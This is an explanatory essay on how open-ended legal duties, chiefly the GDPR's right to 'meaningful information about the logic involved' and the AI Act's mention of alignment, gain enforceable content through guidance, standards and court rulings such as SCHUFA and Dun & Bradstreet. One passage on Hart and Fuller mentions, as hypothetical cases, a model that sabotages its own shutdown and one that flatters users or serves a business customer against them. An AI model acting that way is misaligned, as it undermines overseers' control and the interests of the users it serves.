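# How vague legal duties such as explainability and alignment become enforceable

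## Why laws use vague technical terms, and who gives them meaning

Laws on technology often impose duties in words that no engineer can test directly. A company must give people "meaningful" information, keep data under "reasonable" security, or manage risks related to "alignment". Such a duty is open-ended, meaning that the legislature states it in general words and someone else must later decide what it requires. Regulators, courts, technical committees and the companies themselves make most of these decisions, which determine what a company has to do at least as much as the text does.

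Two phrases from European Union law are examples of vague technical terms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires organisations that take important decisions about people by purely automated means to give those people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models underlying them. *Recital 110*, a paragraph of its preamble, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models.

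To give a rejected applicant "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the GDPR, a bank's compliance officer could send the source code, a list of the data fields the model used, the weight of each field, or a letter explaining that the applicant's income was too low. All of these are information about the logic, but it is unclear which are meaningful, and to whom. Alignment is harder to interpret. A compliance officer at an AI developer would have to decide whether the model should match the intent of the developer, the user or the public, what test would show that it does, and what score is a pass. The closest thing to a concrete task is in an annex of the AI Act, under which some providers must keep a file describing, where applicable, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning" (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). The officer can write that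 description without establishing whether the alignment is any good.

### Rules, standards and what each costs

A speed limit of 50 km/h is what legal theorists call a rule. Lawmakers have already decided how fast is too fast, so the driver, the police officer and the judge need only read a number. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. The driver has to guess what a court would think of her speed on that road in that weather, and the court decides after the event. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the difference is entirely one of timing, since a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterwards. He insisted that a law's level of detail is a separate question, so a one-line law can be a rule, and a page of factors for a judge to weigh is still a standard.

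With a rule, the legislature pays once, at the start, to work out what the law requires. With a standard, that cost recurs each time a company asks its lawyers what the words probably mean and each time a court decides a case. So rules tend to be cheaper when the same question comes up often, and standards when it comes up rarely.

Suppose a precise rule on explanations costs €1,000,000 to research and draft, and each dispute under it costs €1,000 to decide. An open-ended duty costs €100,000 to draft, but each dispute costs €10,000 because experts have to argue over what the duty requires. The rule costs €900,000 more to draft but saves €9,000 per dispute, so it is cheaper overall after 100 disputes. If each company also pays for legal advice, at €500 for the rule and €5,000 for the open-ended duty, the rule is cheaper with more than 200 companies even if nobody ever goes to court.

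By this calculation, a duty that binds thousands of lenders should be written as a rule. Legislatures keep writing open-ended duties for technology partly because rules go out of date. At 25 disputes a year, and leaving aside the cost of advice, the rule in the example has to last four years to pay for itself, and it is hard to think of a technical test for language models written in 2022 that would still be worth applying in 2026. The other reason is that the knowledge needed to write a rule may not exist. Neither a million euros nor any other drafting budget would have produced a rule for alignment in 2024, because researchers had no agreed test. A legislature in that position can postpone the question, but there is no guarantee that anyone will be able to answer it later.

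Most laws mix the two. The documents that a provider of a high-risk AI system must keep, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, include the provider's name and the version of the system, which anyone can check in a minute. Open-ended duties also harden with use: once a court has ruled that a certain letter is not good enough, the next company knows that much in advance. (The vocabulary is unlucky here. A *technical* standard, the kind that engineering committees write, is usually much closer to a rule.)

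### Why better drafting does not remove the problem

Legislators can remove only some of a law's vagueness by choosing sharper words. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic explanation in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, without which nobody could communicate, and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic cannot settle those cases, because it yields a result only after somebody has decided what "vehicle" covers. Someone has to take responsibility for that decision, and can make it sensibly only with some idea of what the rule ought to achieve.

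Hart also described how a judge can get this wrong by picking out a few features of the standard case of a vehicle (it runs on land, carries a person and moves under its own power) and treating them as the test in every case. That judge would ban a child's electric car from the park but allow bicycles. Compliance checklists can lead to the same mistake.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether a ban on vehicles in the park covered it without asking what the ban was for.

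Both points apply here. A bank that ignores a request for "meaningful information" is a core case of violation. A bank that sends forty thousand lines of code presents a problem like Fuller's truck, because the code fits the rule's words but not its purpose. It is literally information about the logic, but it is useless to the person who asked. "Alignment with human intent" has a small core. A model that sabotages its own shutdown presumably falls outside any human's intent, but it is debatable whether the same is true of a model that flatters its user or follows a business customer's instructions against the user's interests, and such cases are common.

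### Who fills in the content

Regulators usually interpret the law first, by publishing guidance. Guidance is quick and often detailed, but courts don't have to follow it. Courts have more authority but are slower. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in *Case C‑203/22* (2025), nearly seven years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

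Standards bodies turn legal requirements into specifications. In the EU, the Commission can request a harmonised standard, and authorities then presume that a product which follows it complies with the law. Companies like this arrangement when a standard exists. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, acknowledges that delays in standards and in setting up national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. For general-purpose models, the AI Act also provides for a code of practice, which providers may sign and follow to show that they comply. The code's drafters therefore decide much of what the duties mean in practice.

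Sometimes the legislature itself goes back and clarifies what a law requires. The same amending law narrowed the definition of "safety component", because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems counted as high-risk. It also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support such understanding, which is much easier to meet. And it banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers, among others, systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The legislators gave examples of safeguards, such as refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. But they explained "adequate" partly by reference to "state-of-the-art" measures, so some of its meaning still depends on people who know the state of the art.

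Companies often give a vague law its meaning, because they have to act while everyone else deliberates. They appoint officers, write policies and set up procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying this process in American employment law. The civil rights statutes of the 1960s forbade discrimination but did not spell out what employers had to do, or explicitly require a particular office or policy. Employers created grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and formal evaluations anyway. As these spread, they came to look like what a decent employer has, lawyers told clients that they offered protection, and judges eventually began to treat them as evidence that no discrimination had occurred. Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations subject to a law supply part of its content.

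*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred non-discrimination from the mere presence of an employer's compliance structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to examine which side won. Trained law students had read every opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure. They counted "deference" only where the judge relied on a structure without examining whether it worked, considered its effectiveness in name only, or relied on it despite admitting that it was defective. Even a minimal examination of whether the structure worked excluded a case, so the figures, if anything, understate deference.

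In federal district courts, where cases start, between a fifth and just under a third of opinions showed deference during the 1970s and 1980s, and more than 35 percent did by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Each structure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. Structures that judges examined and found adequate were associated with a slightly larger drop, but judges deferred almost twice as often as they did this.

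*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how little a court could require of an employer's harassment policy. The policy told the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and contained no promise against retaliation. It also failed to meet guidelines published by the federal agency in charge. The court said that "any reasonable policy will do", set the guidelines aside as non-binding, and found for the employer.

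Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions cannot settle whether deference *causes* employers to win, since a judge may decide first and mention the grievance procedure afterwards. They have two decent replies. The link between deference and employers winning holds among opinions by the same judge. It also holds in rulings on employers' motions to end a case before trial, where judges may not draw inferences against the employee and so have little reason to advertise having drawn one. One kind of structure, hiring goals with timetables for which someone outside would hold the employer to account, did increase the number of women and minorities in management. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, lists as an open question when symbolic structures might be effective.

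The data end in 1999 and cover one field of American law, so they can't be used directly to forecast what will happen with AI, but one finding applies well. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the judges had to rule on something about an organisation that they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A model's alignment is at least as hard to observe as a motive, so a court or regulator that has to judge it will be strongly tempted to look at the developer's safety documents instead.

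### Alignment, explainability and interpretability

Whoever decides what these duties require must also choose among several meanings of the same words. *Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers, its users or society intend. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) similarly describes misalignment as a failure to adhere to intended ethical or operational objectives, which can occur even in a system built to high technical standards. Definitions like these depend on what is intended but don't specify whose intentions count.

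*Explainability* is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced a given result. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design. Their premise is that lawyers, designers and computer scientists all use the term but may mean different things by it. The researchers point out that legal texts leave open whether a company must explain a single decision or the whole system, and whether it must do so before or after the decision.

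*Interpretability* has two senses that are easy to confuse. In research, it means understanding how the computations inside a model produce its output. In the AI Act, it means a user's ability to make sense of that output. The drafters had in mind buyers such as hospitals and banks, which need a good manual explaining what a system's scores mean and how often they are known to be wrong. A provider could write such a manual even if nobody understood the model's internal workings. Researchers want to understand those workings, partly to find out whether a model is doing what it appears to be doing, but even a complete account of them would not help a loan officer use a score.

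### Five questions

A speed limit is enforceable because police can stop drivers, a radar gun measures their speed, officers can compare that speed with the posted limit, a court rules if the driver objects, and violators are fined. An open-ended duty such as explainability likewise needs an enforcer, a way to measure compliance, a standard to compare the result with, someone to settle disputes, and a penalty.

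1. *Who can complain?* The Court of Justice case on the GDPR began with one annoyed customer. As Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* recounts, a mobile phone operator refused "CK" a contract on the strength of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and CK went to the Austrian data protection authority. A badly aligned model may produce no CK, or none until something has gone wrong.
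2. *What must the company produce?* It might be a letter to a customer, a file for an authority, or a test result. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company answered but held some information back.
3. *What is it checked against?* If the only yardstick is the phrase itself, each side can claim to have met it. A numerical threshold, a technical standard or an earlier judgment gives the person checking something to hold the answer up to.
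4. *Who decides?* CK's dispute went from the authority to an administrative court in Vienna and from there to Luxembourg. Where nobody outside the company has both the power and the expertise to rule, the company's own view stands.
5. *What follows a breach?* It may be a fine, damages, an order to change the product, or nothing. Recital 110 by itself belongs under "nothing": it is part of a preamble, and a company can only breach the articles that come after it.

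## The right to an explanation in the GDPR: the text and the first guidance

The articles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) give people a right to some information about automated decisions and a right to challenge those decisions. Only the preamble mentions "an explanation", and lawyers have argued since 2016 about how much that matters.

### What the text requires

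Article 22(1) gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. If the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to take "suitable measures" to protect her. At a minimum, she must be able to express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

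Three other articles set out, in identical words, what the controller must tell the person. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data elsewhere, for instance from a credit reference agency, and Article 15(1)(h) when she asks. The controller must disclose "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling" (profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone). At least for decisions covered by Article 22, it must add "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "the significance and the envisaged consequences of such processing" for her.

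Recital 71, in the preamble, repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) almost word for word but adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

Like Recital 110 of the AI Act, Recital 71 is not binding on its own. Courts use recitals to resolve ambiguities in the articles, but in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". If a court decided that the "suitable measures" required by Article 22(3) include an explanation, an authority could still fine a bank for not giving one, and Recital 71 would be the best argument for that reading.

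### Twenty years of "the logic involved"

The phrase "logic involved" goes back to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. Article 12(a) of the directive gave people "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing" of their data. Each country had to write the directive into its own law, and *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) shows that they did so differently. In France and the UK, companies had to disclose which factors they took into account but not the exact weight of each. Austria's data protection commission thought in 2007 that a company might have to disclose the weights too, depending on its trade secrets, and left this to be decided case by case.

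German law gave people two separate rights. They could ask about the "logical structure" of the processing, and if they received an unfavourable automated decision, they could also ask for the main reasons. But in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA, a credit scoring company, keep its formula secret, including the weights and the groups with which it compared people. The court did not decide what "logic involved" meant because, in its view, there was no automated decision. A human had made the final decision, and the score had only helped to prepare it. Under that reasoning, a company could clearly avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee make the final decision.

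A study for the European Commission had already asked for clarification in 2010. The Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR contained no right to an explanation. The European Parliament's version of November 2013 put one in the article on automated decisions, and extended the article to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. In December 2014 the Council, which represents the national governments, suggested moving the explanation to a recital. The final text followed the Council and kept "solely" without "predominantly". It also replaced "knowledge of the logic" with "meaningful information about the logic", without defining "meaningful".

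### Whether the right exists

Most of the GDPR's wording was old, but it introduced new consequences for ignoring it. The regulation applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine learning researchers that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, so that a person could tell which features mattered most or whether belonging to a minority made a loan less likely. They expected this to be technically hard, because the GDPR could stop companies from hiding things and make them write plainly, but it could not make a large neural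 network simple enough for a human to follow.

Their short legal argument changed between versions. The first relied on Recital 71, and a later one relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead.

Wachter and colleagues replied that this confused different kinds of explanation. A lender can explain how its scoring system works in general, including what data it considers, what the score is for and how a score might affect an interest rate. It can also explain one applicant's score, including the data it used about her and how much each item counted. It can give the general explanation at any time, but it can normally explain an individual decision only after making it. They argued that the public imagined a right to have individual decisions explained, but that no binding provision of the GDPR granted one.

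They had a strong case that Article 22(3) does not create a right to an explanation. Its list of safeguards omits the explanation mentioned in Recital 71, and the drafting history suggests the omission was deliberate. They added that it would be unfair to fine companies for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly laid down. Articles 13 and 14 were no better a basis for the right, because they require the controller to give information around the time it obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain.

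Article 15 was harder for Wachter and colleagues, since a person can ask for information after a refusal. They relied on the word "envisaged", which refers to the future, and on the German text, which refers to intended effects. They also argued that the same words should mean the same thing in all three articles. The argument from "envisaged" seems thin, because the word describes the consequences and not the logic. Wachter and colleagues conceded that the wording could not settle the matter and relied instead on how countries had applied the 1995 directive. They concluded that people had only a "right to be informed" about the system in general.

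Later in 2017, Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that both sides had neglected the most important word, "meaningful". Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is presumably not an engineer. They proposed to test this by what the information enables her to do. At a minimum, she should understand a decision well enough to use her other rights, for example to contest it or to work out whether she has a discrimination claim. They wanted to leave the method open, partly because a fixed list of required contents might rule out useful models that companies could explain in some other way. The French and Dutch versions of the GDPR, which refer to "useful" information, gave them some support.

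Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. They pointed out that a trained model generally produces the same output from the same inputs, so anyone who has a complete account of the model and knows an applicant's data can work out why she was refused. That is true of a complete account, but neither side thought that the GDPR required one. A summary can describe the system accurately without explaining the decision. If a lender writes that income makes up 40 percent of the score on average, an applicant still won't know that she was refused because of an unpaid bill at an old address. Selbst and Powles argued more convincingly that such a summary would not be meaningful, as the GDPR requires, at least for someone who wants to contest a refusal.

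They also complained that Wachter and colleagues had found a right to an explanation of how systems work, yet chose a title denying that a right to explanation exists. They warned that the first company to be sued would cite that title. Much of the dispute was about what to call the right. The substantive disagreement was over whether a rejected applicant could demand the reasons for her own rejection, and the Court of Justice answered that question only in 2025.

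### Whether it would help

In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), the legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology researcher Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would help people much. The right would cover few decisions because of the word "solely", the requirement of a significant effect and the protection of trade secrets. People often don't know that a machine has made a decision about them. And data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. If a lender truthfully tells a woman that her income was too low, she still can't tell from that explanation whether the lender refuses women more often than men with the same finances.

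Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which companies hand out explanations and nothing else improves. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that individual rights in privacy law had long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. They put more hope in parts of the GDPR that don't depend on anyone complaining, such as the duty to assess a system's risks in advance. They also wanted regulators and civil society groups to have the power to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias. These measures would help with the woman's problem, but they wouldn't help the applicant who wants to know about the unpaid bill.

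### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted companies to explain their decisions whether or not the law required it. With Chris Russell, they proposed a way to do this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that people want explanations to understand a decision, to contest it or to get a better result next time, and that none of these requires them to see a model's internal logic. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed at £45,000.

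Many changes might reverse a refusal, so the method looks for the smallest. In slightly simplified notation, the lender's computer searches for the hypothetical applicant x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant's data, f(x′) is the model's score for the hypothetical applicant and y′ is the score needed for approval. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the second, d, is the distance between the hypothetical applicant and the real one. The computer raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until the score is close enough to the target.

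Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell measured distance by dividing the change in each item by that item's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is roughly how far a typical person in the data is from the middle value. A change of €5,000 therefore counts as small for an item that varies widely between people and large for one that hardly varies.

Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's income in thousands of euros by two, subtracts three times her debts in thousands, and lends if the score is at least 45. An applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €10,000 scores 60 − 30 = 30. She could reach 45 by earning €7,500 more or owing €5,000 less. If the median absolute deviation is €10,000 for income and €4,000 for debt, dividing each change by the corresponding deviation gives a distance of 7.5/10 = 0.75 for the raise and 5/4 = 1.25 for the repayment. Combinations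 of the two that just reach 45 have distances in between. The raise is therefore the smallest change, so the lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €37,500.

The search gets closer to this answer as λ increases. At 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best solution is to change nothing. At 0.01, the hypothetical income is €36,250, which gives a score of 42.5, and at 0.1 it is €37,375, which gives a score of 44.75.

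The applicant gets an explanation she can read, and the lender reveals neither its formula nor its weights. The lender can use the same method on a neural network that nobody understands. But the result depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Without the division, the lender would have told her to repay €5,000, because that is less than €7,500. She might find it much easier to pay off a car loan than to get a 25 percent raise. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommended offering several counterfactuals for this reason, but the company would choose which ones to offer.

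A counterfactual can also hide a mistake. If the applicant really owes only €5,000 and the lender has an old figure, she qualified all along. But a letter about her income gives her no reason to check her debts.

### What the regulators asked for

Companies needed instructions before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft in October 2017 and a final version in February 2018. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) turned several of the GDPR's phrases into tasks:

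| Words in the GDPR | What the Working Party asked for | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| "based solely on automated processing" | To escape Article 22, a company needs a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data | How far the reviewer may rely on the score |
| "similarly significantly affects" | Companies should expect the article to cover decisions on credit, jobs, health services and education, but not most targeted advertising | Where the threshold lies, which the Working Party found "difficult to be precise" about |
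| "logic involved" | Tell the person, in simple terms, the rationale or the criteria | How many criteria, and in how much detail |
| "meaningful" | Give enough information for her to understand the reasons for the decision | How anyone would check that she does |
| "envisaged consequences" | Give real examples of possible effects, such as an app showing how fictional drivers' habits change their insurance premiums | Which effects a company may leave out |
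| "suitable measures" | Offer a simple way to get a human review and contest the decision, and check regularly for errors and bias | Whether a company that explains no individual decisions breaches Article 22(3) |

The guidance in the first row closed much of the loophole in the SCHUFA case, at least in the regulators' view. The Working Party also told companies that they could not use trade secrets or complexity as an excuse for refusing all information.

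Under the guidance, companies were to describe the categories of data, why these were relevant, how they built any profile and how they used it in a decision. They did not have to disclose the full algorithm or give "a complex explanation of the algorithms used". Selbst and Powles noted that the draft had also recommended providing the mathematics where experts needed it to verify how the process worked. The corresponding recommendation in the final version omits this. An applicant can read the company's description, but neither she nor an expert could use it to test whether the description is true.

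The guidelines supported both sides of the central dispute. They required information comprehensive enough for a person to understand "the reasons for the decision", which is close to what Selbst and Powles wanted. But on Article 15, the Working Party wrote that the controller should provide information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision", and give the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level". That is almost exactly Wachter and colleagues' position. The Working Party then quoted Recital 71, which lists a right to an explanation among the suitable safeguards, and told controllers to provide a simple way to exercise "these rights".

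The model answer for a rejected loan applicant shows how a cautious company could read the guidance. The lender explains that credit scoring helps it to lend fairly and responsibly. It lists the main characteristics it considered, including details from the application form, past payment arrears and public records of fraud or insolvency, and gives their sources and relevance. It says that it regularly tests its methods, and it tells her whom to contact for a reconsideration. A lender could send nearly the same letter to everyone it rejects, and the applicant would not learn whether the problem was arrears, insolvency or something she wrote on the form.

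The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), dealt with that gap more directly. In guidance of May 2020, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020), the latter being the UK's national institute for data science and AI, gave companies practical steps for explaining decisions, including those in which AI only assists a human. They distinguished process-based explanations, about how an organisation designs and runs its system, from outcome-based explanations, about what happened in a particular case. A company should consider both. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* divides the content further into six types:

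- *Rationale*: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- *Responsibility*: who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- *Data*: what data went into the decision, and how the organisation used them.
- *Fairness*: what the organisation did to avoid bias.
- *Safety and performance*: how accurate, reliable and secure the system is.
- *Impact*: what effects the system may have on the person and on society.

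A company's staff could use this list to produce a document for most of the types of explanation, but the rationale is harder. One of the six tasks in the guidance is to translate the rationale of a system's results into "useable and easily understandable reasons". For models too complex to read directly, the ICO and the Turing Institute described supplementary tools that extract some of their workings, though these tools may not show what actually drove a decision. The organisation also decides which types matter most in its own case, so two lenders can follow the same guidance and give the same applicant quite different explanations.

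The ICO warned in its *Explaining decisions made with AI summary* that organisations which fail to explain AI-assisted decisions could face regulatory action. But the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* describes the guidance as good practice and "not a statutory code", so a company that ignored all six types of explanation would break the law only if it also failed to give "meaningful information" or breached another duty in the legislation. The ICO placed the full guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, under review after the UK changed its data protection law in June 2025.

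## How courts settled what an explanation must contain

In April 2023, judges in Amsterdam decided what "meaningful information about the logic involved" required of Uber and Ola, almost two years before the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the phrase. Both companies run apps that match taxi drivers with passengers, and both had refused to tell drivers, most of whom worked in Britain, how the software made decisions about them. In March 2021, a lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

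### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings on 4 April 2023. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the claimants were four drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, six who had asked Uber for their data and three who had asked Ola for theirs.

In the dismissal case, the court had to decide whether a machine had made the decision. Uber's software searched for fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees of its risk team then took the final step. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber did not explain what these employees knew, what qualified them or how they had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had asked these drivers for their side, and it found that the employees' review was not "much more than a purely symbolic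 act". The fourth driver's challenge to the dismissal under Article 22 failed because the driver had attended a personal interview before Uber closed the account, which persuaded the court that a human had intervened.

The same driver's request for an explanation also failed, because the appeal court held that Article 15(1)(h) covers only the automated decisions "referred to in Article 22". The article requires information "at least in those cases", which could mean that it covers other decisions too. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, found the court's reading understandable but preferred that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that has a competent person make the final decision does not have to explain it under this article, however much the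 software contributed.

The other two cases concerned everyday decisions, such as which driver got a ride and what it paid. The court looked at the whole series of decisions, although a single fare hardly "significantly affects" anyone. Uber's system set the price of every ride, so "taken as a whole" it determined how much a driver could earn. Generalising from such rulings, Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that a sequence of automated steps can fall under Article 22 because of its combined effect on someone's livelihood or access to credit.

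The court required information about the factors in the decisions and their weight "at an aggregate level", complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. Both standards come from the regulators' 2018 guidelines, which the court did not have to follow. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people get around its fraud controls. The court answered that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could share part of the information.

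Even this more specific order did not produce an answer. In October 2023 Amsterdam's district court found that Uber had given two of the dismissed drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already called symbolic, and none about the automated part. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, the penalties were accruing at €4,000 a day, so Uber had by then been in default for 146 days. (The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*.)

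### A credit score as a decision

A driver whom Uber dismisses knows which company to ask for an explanation, but a rejected borrower often has to deal with both the bank that refused her and the credit agency that supplied the score. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the credit agency SCHUFA's scores as only preparation for the bank's decision, which allowed SCHUFA to keep its formula secret.

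The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that approach in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused "OQ" a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not reveal which items it had considered or how it had weighted them. It also said that its business customers made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

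The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA made this calculation automatically. The Court considered the effect significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. So if a third party "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

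The Court also pointed out that SCHUFA would otherwise have no duty to disclose its information about the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have that duty, but it generally would not have the information.

After this judgment, a lender cannot take the score outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal, because the credit agency has already made the relevant decision. The score may fall outside Article 22 if the employee actually weighs other evidence, since the lender may then not be drawing strongly on the score. The Court did not say how far a score's influence can fall short of "almost all cases" and still be enough, and national courts have had to work that out.

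The Court did settle an older argument, which Mike reviews, over whether Article 22 only lets people object to automated decisions. It held that the article prohibits them in principle, whether or not anyone objects, unless an exception applies. In a 2026 Dutch class action, the foundation WIE International relies on that prohibition to challenge Uber's automated pay and ride allocation.

### The €10 phone contract

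SCHUFA established which company owed the explanation. The Court later decided what the explanation had to contain, in the case of CK, the Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind CK's score. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. CK already knew that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found that this did not enable her to understand how her score had come about. The court ruled that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h), either by failing to provide meaningful information or at least by failing to justify why it could not.

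That ruling became final, and CK asked the city of Vienna, the responsible authority, to enforce it. The city refused because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since losing. The court had found a breach but had not specified what CK should receive, so the city could accept an answer that the court had already ruled inadequate.

CK sued again. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna Administrative Court now had to determine exactly what the company must do, and it appointed an expert to help. The expert thought that CK needed at least:

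- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as age bands.

The company was also to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

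The information that CK had received, including a score, showed a very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that the right to receive information would be useless if a company could send incorrect information and nobody could check it. In February 2022, the court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" required and what to do about trade secrets.

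### From "logic involved" to "procedure and principles"

The Court began with the wording. Every language version of an EU law has equal force, and their words for "meaningful" differ in sense. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words emphasise importance. The English word and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean both that information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

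The Court interpreted "logic" in the same way. The Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted both meanings. The phrase therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company uses personal data to reach a particular result.

That alone might have justified the expert's whole list. But the Court also considered the context, particularly Article 12. This article requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, so a company can break the law by sending too much information.

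The Court's argument from purpose did most to settle the academic dispute. The Court held that the main reason for giving someone this information is to let her use her rights under Article 22(3) to express her view and contest the decision. She cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court added that Recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

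Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that Article 15 required only general information about the system. The Court rejected that conclusion but did not discuss their argument, which was based on the word "envisaged". Its reasoning resembles that of Selbst and Powles, who had proposed judging information by what it enables a person to do. The legislators had left the right to an explanation out of Article 22(3) and put it in the preamble, and the Court in effect restored it through a different article.

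The test that came out of this is that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The Court gave some indications of what that means:

| Answer | What the Court held |
|---|---|
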